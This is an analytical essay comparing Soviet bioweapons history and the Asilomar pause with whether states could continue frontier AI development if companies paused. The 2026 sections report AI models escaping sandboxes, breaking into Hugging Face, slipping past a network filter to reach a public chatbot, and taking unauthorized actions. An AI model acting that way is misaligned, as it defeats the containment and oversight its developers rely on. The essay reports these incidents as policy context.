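Zilinskas (2016) notes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that most documents on the American programme are public, while the Soviet ones are still secret. Information about the Soviet programme comes mainly from scientists in its civilian branch, a few of whom defected. These scientists knew what they had made, but much less about why their leaders wanted it.

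### Why the United States stopped

The United States could easily have kept its biological weapons. It had been developing them since 1943, and in the 1960s it tested them on animals over large stretches of the Pacific. President Richard Nixon ordered a review in May 1969. On 25 November he announced that the country would destroy its stocks and do only defensive research.

The papers written for Nixon's National Security Council expressed doubt that biological weapons added much. A disease takes days to disable an enemy, and the wind can carry it to the wrong people. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted to keep some offensive research, but the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, favoured giving it up.

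Another danger was that other countries would copy the weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, argued that germs could give a poor country a cheap way to kill on the scale of a nuclear bomb. The richest nuclear power therefore had more to lose than to gain by showing that germ weapons worked. Meselson was a friend of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, and *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* says their friendship played a significant role in the decision.

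Nixon had political reasons as well. Thousands of sheep had died in Utah in 1968 after the army tested nerve gas nearby, and protesters were condemning the use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam. Giving up germ weapons answered some of this criticism while letting him keep the herbicides, the tear gas and a stock of chemical weapons. It also helped American diplomats by letting Nixon support a treaty against biological weapons that Britain had just proposed.

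The United States therefore lost little by giving up biological weapons. Many of its own officials thought they were nearly useless, and it still had a far more powerful weapon.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but allows work with dangerous germs for protective or peaceful purposes. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

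The Soviet government had long objected to foreign inspectors, and American officials doubted that inspections would find a small laboratory anyway. The United States had already given up its biological weapons, so the officials thought it had little to lose by signing.

Later attempts to add inspections failed. Since 1987 members have been supposed to file yearly reports on their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but nobody checks the reports. Diplomats spent much of the 1990s on a plan for inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001. Wasil and colleagues describe two American objections: a member that cheated could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities", and inspectors might expose companies' trade secrets. The two are compatible, because an inspector could well learn a drug company's secrets and still miss a weapons laboratory that nobody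 had declared. AI companies would probably raise the objection about trade secrets if inspectors wanted to examine their models.

### How a chemist won over the generals

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since about 1928, but by the late 1960s the programme was producing so little that some commanders considered ending it. Like Nixon's advisers, they thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary.

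Zilinskas gives much of the credit for the revival of the Soviet biological weapons programme to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted chemist who advised the Soviet leadership. Ovchinnikov knew that Soviet biology had fallen far behind, because for decades the state had suppressed genetics in favour of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko's false theories. He seems to have decided that only the military would pay for Soviet biologists to catch up. He reportedly said that the party's Central Committee would not fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The quotation may be apocryphal, but nearly all the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg interviewed considered Ovchinnikov the most influential person in getting the new programme approved.

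Google and Anthropic declined work that the Pentagon already wanted. Ovchinnikov, by contrast, had to persuade the Soviet generals to want what he was offering, and Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of biological weapons, helped him. If Soviet biologists had refused as a group, the old programme might have faded away, though a biologist who refused to work for the state had no other employer.

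Many Soviet officials treated the American renunciation as a trick, although it should have weakened Ovchinnikov's case. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. At mandatory briefings, the KGB told scientists in the Soviet programme that the Americans were still making biological weapons.

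The United States had encouraged this belief. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes an American deception campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied that a secret programme existed. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake". Still, Zilinskas thinks the most senior Soviet intelligence officers must have known that the Americans had ended their programme. Some of the distrust was probably sincere, but people who wanted funding also used it as a convenient argument.

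### Biopreparat

A top-secret edict of 1971 gave priority to military biotechnology and ordered the creation of Biopreparat. The organisation looked like part of the civilian industry that made medicines and food supplements, but it secretly answered to the Ministry of Defence. The cover worked because the civilian industry was real, and a visitor who saw large fermentation tanks in a drug factory had no particular reason to suspect a weapon.

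Ken Alibek was Biopreparat's second-in-command for four years before he defected in 1992. In his testimony to Congress, *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations* (1998), he said it had about 32,000 employees at 40 facilities, out of more than 60,000 people in the whole programme. *Bioweapons from Russia*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, gives about 40,000 for Biopreparat, including some 9,000 scientists and engineers, and 70,000 overall. The article also relies on Alibek, so it does not independently confirm his testimony.

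According to Alibek, the Soviet Union stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons each of plague and smallpox. It also prepared weapons against crops and livestock. After 1972 its scientists used genetic engineering to make antibiotic-resistant bacteria and to combine viruses. Alibek says Soviet planners preferred diseases that had no vaccine or treatment, whereas the old American programme studied only diseases for which it had one or the other.

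Nobody outside Russia has seen the plans for using these weapons. The scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed guessed that the targets were China's huge population and any Americans who survived a nuclear war.

The treaty did deprive the Soviet government of one benefit of biological weapons, which is deterrence. A weapon can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, and after signing the convention the government could not admit to having any.

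### Sverdlovsk and the defectors

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* explains that staff had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and run the machines for several hours without replacing it. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1988, Soviet doctors presented that explanation in the United States, where Meselson and several colleagues found it plausible but wanted more evidence.

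After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues visited Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993 (*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, 1994). The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team interviewed families, read gravestones and used a list the Russian government had drawn up to compensate relatives. They identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died. Other estimates are higher, and witnesses spoke of about 105 deaths.

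The team mapped where 66 of the patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from the military plant. Sheep and cattle had died farther along the same line, in villages up to 50 kilometres away. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended army reserve classes next to the plant, starting on 2 April. The wind blew along the strip on 2 April and hardly ever did so again that month. Contaminated meat could not have produced this pattern.

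American officials suspected the truth by 1980, but the programme continued. The Soviet army closed the Sverdlovsk production plant and moved the work to Kazakhstan.

The West learned the programme's real size in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain. The Soviet Union had signed the convention 17 years earlier. The British and American governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev to open the laboratories. Inspectors visited some of them in 1991, but Alibek says their hosts hid as much of the evidence as they could.

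President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered the work to end. Russia destroyed stockpiles and cut staff, but the Ministry of Defence never let foreign inspectors into its own institutes, although Russia had promised to let them in. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials have gone back to saying that the Soviet programme was purely defensive. The US State Department has said since 2021 that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

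### The pause in civilian laboratories

While Biopreparat was growing, biologists elsewhere were holding back. In the early 1970s they had learned to make recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Some worried that they might create a new disease by accident. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues to postpone certain experiments. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes two kinds:

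- giving bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already have
- joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria can copy and pass on

The pause, which The Scientist's *Another Asilomar* calls voluntary and widely accepted, lasted about seven months. Cobb's *Money and murder* (2025) reports that some 150 people, mostly American scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this agreement into guidelines in 1976, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia.

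The pause gave biologists time to write safety rules before the technique spread. It probably held because the field was small, the request was specific, and nobody had to give up the research for good. Laboratories also depended on public grants, so the NIH could enforce the later guidelines by withholding money. The feared diseases did not appear, and within a few years the NIH began relaxing the rules. Commercial biotechnology was harder to regulate. According to OODA Loop's *Beneath the biotech boom*, the MIT historian Robin Scheffler holds that Asilomar's principles suited academic research and that standards for industry came later.

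The organisers of the Asilomar conference kept biological warfare off the agenda on the grounds that the Biological Weapons Convention already covered it, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). Three of the Soviet scientists who attended hid their links to their country's weapons work. Meselson, who knew more about biological warfare than almost any other biologist, did not attend.

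The Soviet programme set out to make bacteria newly resistant to antibiotics, which Berg's letter had asked scientists not to do. Its scientists worked in secret, so colleagues abroad could not notice a breach or shame them for it, and their funders wanted the experiments done. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that individual scientists organised Asilomar, while states made the convention. The scientists at Asilomar left weapons to the convention, which relied on governments to police themselves.

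### How well the comparison fits AI

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that restraint was easier with biological and chemical weapons because they had limited military value. That fits the American decision to give up biological weapons but not the Soviet decision to build them. A weapon's value to a state depends partly on whom its leaders listen to. Both countries had nuclear weapons and officers who thought biological weapons were useless, but in Moscow the supporters of biological weapons prevailed.

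Military AI hardly needs an advocate like Ovchinnikov. Armed forces already use AI every day, and they have nothing that could replace it the way nuclear weapons could replace biological ones. Only governments wanted tons of anthrax, whereas ordinary customers pay for most of the research behind frontier models. The same paper notes that commercial competition would keep AI advancing even if states agreed to stop competing militarily, and that military competition would do the same if companies slowed down. States are therefore much more likely to pursue military AI than they were to pursue biological weapons, and they can start from what companies have already built.

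Secret work on a frontier model should be easier to find than a small germ laboratory, because training such a model takes large data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares advanced chips to nuclear material, since both are expensive, can be counted and come from few suppliers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites researcher Mauricio Baker's argument that checking compliance with an AI agreement could become about as manageable as nuclear arms control if inspectors focused on hardware.

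However, size alone may not reveal a weapons programme. Biopreparat had dozens of sites and tens of thousands of staff, but Western governments did not understand what it was, because its factories had a believable civilian purpose. Data centres have an even more believable one. An inspector who counted chips might discover that a country was training a very large model, but not whether the model would write software or plan air strikes. Adapting a finished model takes so little computing power that the inspector would probably miss it. Chip inspections would therefore be more useful for enforcing a limit on the size of new models than limits on use, such as Anthropic's two.

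As an insider, Pasechnik revealed more about Biopreparat than years of outside observation had. Insiders also exposed what Unit 8200 was storing with Microsoft. A secret AI project would also need skilled staff who understood what they were building. Some of them might talk if they could do so safely, but Pasechnik had to leave his country before he could talk.

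## Could a government build the frontier models that companies pause?

Companies have most of the data centres and skilled staff that a state would need to build frontier models, secretly or openly. In most of the earlier cases, a government could turn to a competitor of the company that declined, but it could not do that if every leading company stopped developing more capable models. That has not happened, though in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of this work for a while.

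### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off testing environment, and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Astra, OpenAI's next model, was not involved. But on 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra might have "critical" cyber abilities, the highest level in its safety framework.

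The company described its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well, on the newest models it meant to release. It used the time to strengthen its sandboxes and monitor more of its training. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested smaller ones.

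The second pause followed another escape. On 20 September, an AI agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the company's network filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI says the pause ended on 1 October, 11 days after the escape. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

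Anthropic said in mid-August that it did not need to pause if it followed its own safeguards, but Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that it had stopped some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, after three incidents that it disclosed in July. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

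Both companies paused to fix particular faults and then resumed work. GPT-6.2 Astra is now among the strongest models sold to the public. No government had much reason to take over work that would restart within weeks, so these pauses are poor evidence of what a state would do during a long one, though they are better evidence of what a company loses by pausing.

### Why a company avoids pausing alone

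Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, or about $1.9 billion every two weeks. In 2025 roughly half of the company's computing went to research and training, and the rest to serving customers. If the split is still the same, two weeks of research computing costs about $960 million. The August pause wasted less than that, because it covered only some of the research and OpenAI could use the chips for safety tests. But the company wrote of "great cost and delays", and some of the cost is permanent because monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

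The lost time probably matters more. AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones in early December. A leading company that paused for three months while everyone else continued might then be selling a model no better than one its customers could download.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both do better by cooperating, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies described the same pressure not to slow down alone in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that they asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development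 if that became necessary. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the statement. According to The Decoder, the signatories think countries face this pressure too.

A pause can also help a company keep its researchers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that without a pause, more of OpenAI's researchers would have left.

### The lawsuit over slowing down together

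If the companies all paused together, none would fall behind the others, but their agreement might violate antitrust law. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to cooperate in slowing down. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with him the same day. On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers nationwide and argue that slower progress would reduce the value of their subscriptions, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

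The plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to slow down together, not to one company slowing down by itself. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) quotes their complaint that the companies want to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

The plaintiffs' main difficulty will be proving that the companies made an agreement. Four executives can publicly support the same idea without agreeing to act on it. American law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for something, which covers much of the July statement. But if the plaintiffs proved an agreement, the companies might struggle to defend it on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a group of engineers argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected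 that defense and said the argument should be made to Congress.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman thought the companies could start without one. President Trump rejected their calls for regulation.

Two weeks before the lawsuit, the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws had urged the companies to do roughly what the plaintiffs object to. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they asked all frontier developers to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing their work, but a letter from state lawmakers does not protect anyone from federal antitrust law.

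The lawsuit makes a long joint pause less likely. It would not affect a government that wanted to build models itself.

### How much computing power governments have

Epoch AI estimates that companies owned 40% of the world's AI computing power in 2019 and 80% in 2025. Governments and universities together had less than 20% in 2025. Public computing power was growing 1.8-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for private computing power. At those rates, the public share would fall to about 12% by late 2026.

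These shares are approximate. They come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 machines but only 10–20% of existing capacity, and could easily have missed secret government machines. Companies also dominate Epoch AI's separate count of chips by owner, in which Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025.

The table compares individual sites in units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. The company figures come from Epoch AI, while those for the two government machines are rough conversions from the number and type of their chips.

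| Site | Owner | Size in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, California | US government | About 44,000 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, China | Alibaba | About 130,000 (January 2026) |
| Solstice, Illinois (announced) | US Department of Energy, with Nvidia and Oracle | About 230,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | About 820,000 (projected for June 2026) |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | About 1.1 million (projected for July 2026) |

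El Capitan, the US government's fastest supercomputer, has just over 44,000 AMD processors, according to ScienceBlog's *El Capitan Supercomputer Dominates Three Global Rankings*. Colossus 2 is about 25 times larger. In June 2026 LineShine, a Chinese machine at a national centre in Shenzhen, overtook El Capitan at the top of the TOP500 (2026), a ranking of the world's supercomputers. But the ranking tests the high-precision arithmetic that scientists use in simulations, and LineShine has only general-purpose processors, which are poorly suited to training large AI models.

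A training run that needs 200,000 H100s for 90 days would take about 16 days on Colossus 2, if a single run could use the whole site. It would take more than 13 months on El Capitan, and that machine's main use, nuclear weapons simulations, would have to stop.

The US government is expanding its AI supercomputers, mostly in partnership with companies. The largest one planned for the Department of Energy's laboratories, Solstice, would have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*. That would make it about as large as the biggest company site of early 2025.

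The department also runs the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. The programme's first supercomputer, Lux, went live at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in November, according to *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026). *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are contributing $2.4 billion worth of AI tools and computing time.

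### Money and people

A rich state could afford to train a frontier model. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, collects estimates of what training has cost:

| OpenAI model | Year | Estimated training cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | $43,000 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | $4–5 million |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | $60–100 million |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | About $500 million |

Grogan argues that the rising costs were never technically necessary, because DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million to train R1. That figure leaves out earlier research and failed experiments, which are a large part of the expense. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of its models. DeepSeek was also trying to match what OpenAI had already shown to be possible. A state that continued during a general pause would be trying to go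 further than anyone had before, and would have to pay for its own failed experiments.

The Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group for 2027, more than OpenAI plans to spend on computing power in 2026. Chips may be harder to get than money. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will spend $770 billion on capital investments this year, and a government would be competing with them for chips from the same factories.

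Staff would be even harder to find. Stanford University's AI Index reported that about 71% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2022, and 20% into universities. The main US federal pay scale stops below $200,000 a year, a fraction of what a leading company pays its best researchers. The government could avoid that limit by hiring through a contractor, but some of the people it most needed might not want to join. If the companies had stopped because their researchers thought the next model was dangerous, those researchers would have little reason to build it for the government.

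Public bodies have trained large models before. In 2022 an international group of researchers trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. Abu Dhabi's state-funded Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B in 2023, and Swiss public universities released Apertus in 2025. Unit 8200's Arabic model is a more specialised example.

None of these was a frontier model. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six calculations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, it learns from. Apertus has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations. GPT-4, released two years earlier, is estimated to have taken around 2 × 10²⁵, more than three times as many.

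### Four ways for a state to continue

A state could set up its own laboratory. This would give it the most control, but it would have to find the staff and learn much of what the companies already know. Building the data centre might not be the slowest step. According to Epoch AI, the Colossus 2 data centre grew from nothing in February 2025 to about 280,000 H100 equivalents that October.

A government could also pay a contractor to run the project. The University of California ran Los Alamos for the US government while scientists there designed the atomic bomb, and contractors still run most of the Department of Energy's laboratories. An AI contractor could pay higher salaries than the government and rent computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and Epoch AI finds that the leading developers do not use most of the world's AI computing power. If Anthropic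 stopped training, Amazon would still own its data centre in Indiana and could rent the idle part to the government. A pause by AI developers would therefore have much less effect if the cloud companies didn't join it.

The fastest way for a government to build a paused model would be to take over the company's models, code and staff. The training run is already designed, and the staff know how to restart it. The law is a serious obstacle in the United States. President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that he needed authority from Congress. The Defense Production Act might let a president demand a product, but it is doubtful that it covers a model nobody has built. China's government would face much weaker legal resistance, though Epoch AI's records suggest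 that it too would depend on companies for much of its computing power.

Finally, a state could start from an open-weight model, which Grogan thinks would give it the most secure control. He points out that GPT-5 performed better than GPT-4.5 despite using less computing power in its first stage of training, because OpenAI put more work into the later stages. A state might similarly improve an existing model without repeating the most expensive part of training. It is uncertain how far a state could get this way, because the later stages also need skilled people, and no better open-weight models would appear if all the companies that train them paused.

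### Should a state lead the work?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that start-ups could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be too powerful to leave to a chief executive. He preferred to have it controlled through a chain of command and constitutional checks that had been used for centuries. Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as people.

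Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to. If superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone else, a rival who saw it coming might attack first. A rushed project would also be more likely to lose control of what it built. Patell and Guest note that experts disagree widely about how likely a rival is to attack, and that a rival might wrongly believe the state was behind the companies' own work.

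Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson are more worried about a single project's domestic effects. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), they tentatively conclude that merging the companies' efforts would be a bad idea, mainly because it would give too few people too much power. Competing companies can expose one another's failures and offer customers an alternative. Grogan, who welcomes state control, also expects classified AI to develop in ways the public cannot see or measure.

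A state-led project could also restrain AI development. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed that an international consortium should be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Their plan would require agreement among rivals who currently trust one another very little.

Aschenbrenner's argument about spies is strong if the companies paused because their models might be stolen, but much weaker if they paused because the models kept escaping from sandboxes, since a government laboratory would have the same problem and less experience of dealing with it. The laboratory might be more willing to accept delays because it has no customers to lose, but an official who believed China was about to overtake the United States would be under at least as much pressure to move quickly as a chief executive.

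### What governments say they want

By early December 2026, the American, Chinese and British governments had made no binding commitments to stop the development of superintelligence, and none had publicly ordered a state laboratory to build it.

President Trump has sent mixed signals about AI. The Associated Press reported in September that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". On 4 October, according to the Washington Examiner, he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The administration uses the term loosely, so the name does not necessarily mean that it plans to build superintelligence. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026), for example, applies "Super Intelligence (SI) for science" to a set of 297 research projects. In November Trump told Reuters that he did not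 mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to the magazine Reason, it would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent systems and others that show listed warning signs. The bill has not become law. The incoming Democratic majorities improve its chances, but Trump would still have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto. To stop the government from building these systems itself, a law like this would also have to bind government laboratories and contractors, including those doing secret work.

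Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay in November warning that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. Such an essay can show what leaders are willing to have discussed, but it does not commit them to anything. Also in November, China's planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards.

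Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. According to the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that none of the written statements released after the talks included this. The most practical result so far came after an earlier summit in September, when the United States announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

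On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use. Countries have not yet negotiated a text.

Most of these statements are about human control. A government could pursue superintelligence and still claim to have kept its word by putting a general in charge of the project and giving him an off switch.

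### How long would a pause hold?

A pause by companies on frontier models should delay a government longer than company restraint did with face search, which was cheap to copy. But the length of the delay depends heavily on which companies pause.

If one American company paused, the Pentagon could use its competitors' models, several of which it already has on classified networks. If every American company paused but Chinese companies did not, the best open-weight models would, at their recent pace, catch up with the paused American ones within a few months. The US government would then have a strong reason to make American companies resume development.

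If every leading company in the world stopped, the United States or China could probably continue within months by taking over a willing or obedient company. A new state laboratory would probably need one to three years to assemble the chips and staff and complete its first frontier model, though this is a guess based on how quickly companies have built data centres and how far public models have lagged behind the frontier. Most other countries might not be able to build a frontier model at all. A pause would make catching up easier, because the companies' models would have stopped improving.

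AI itself could shorten these times. The July statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". A state with a copy of a model that could do most of this research would need far fewer human experts, so experts' reluctance to work for it would matter less. Companies that wanted a pause to hold would therefore have more influence if they stopped before building such a model than if they stopped afterward.
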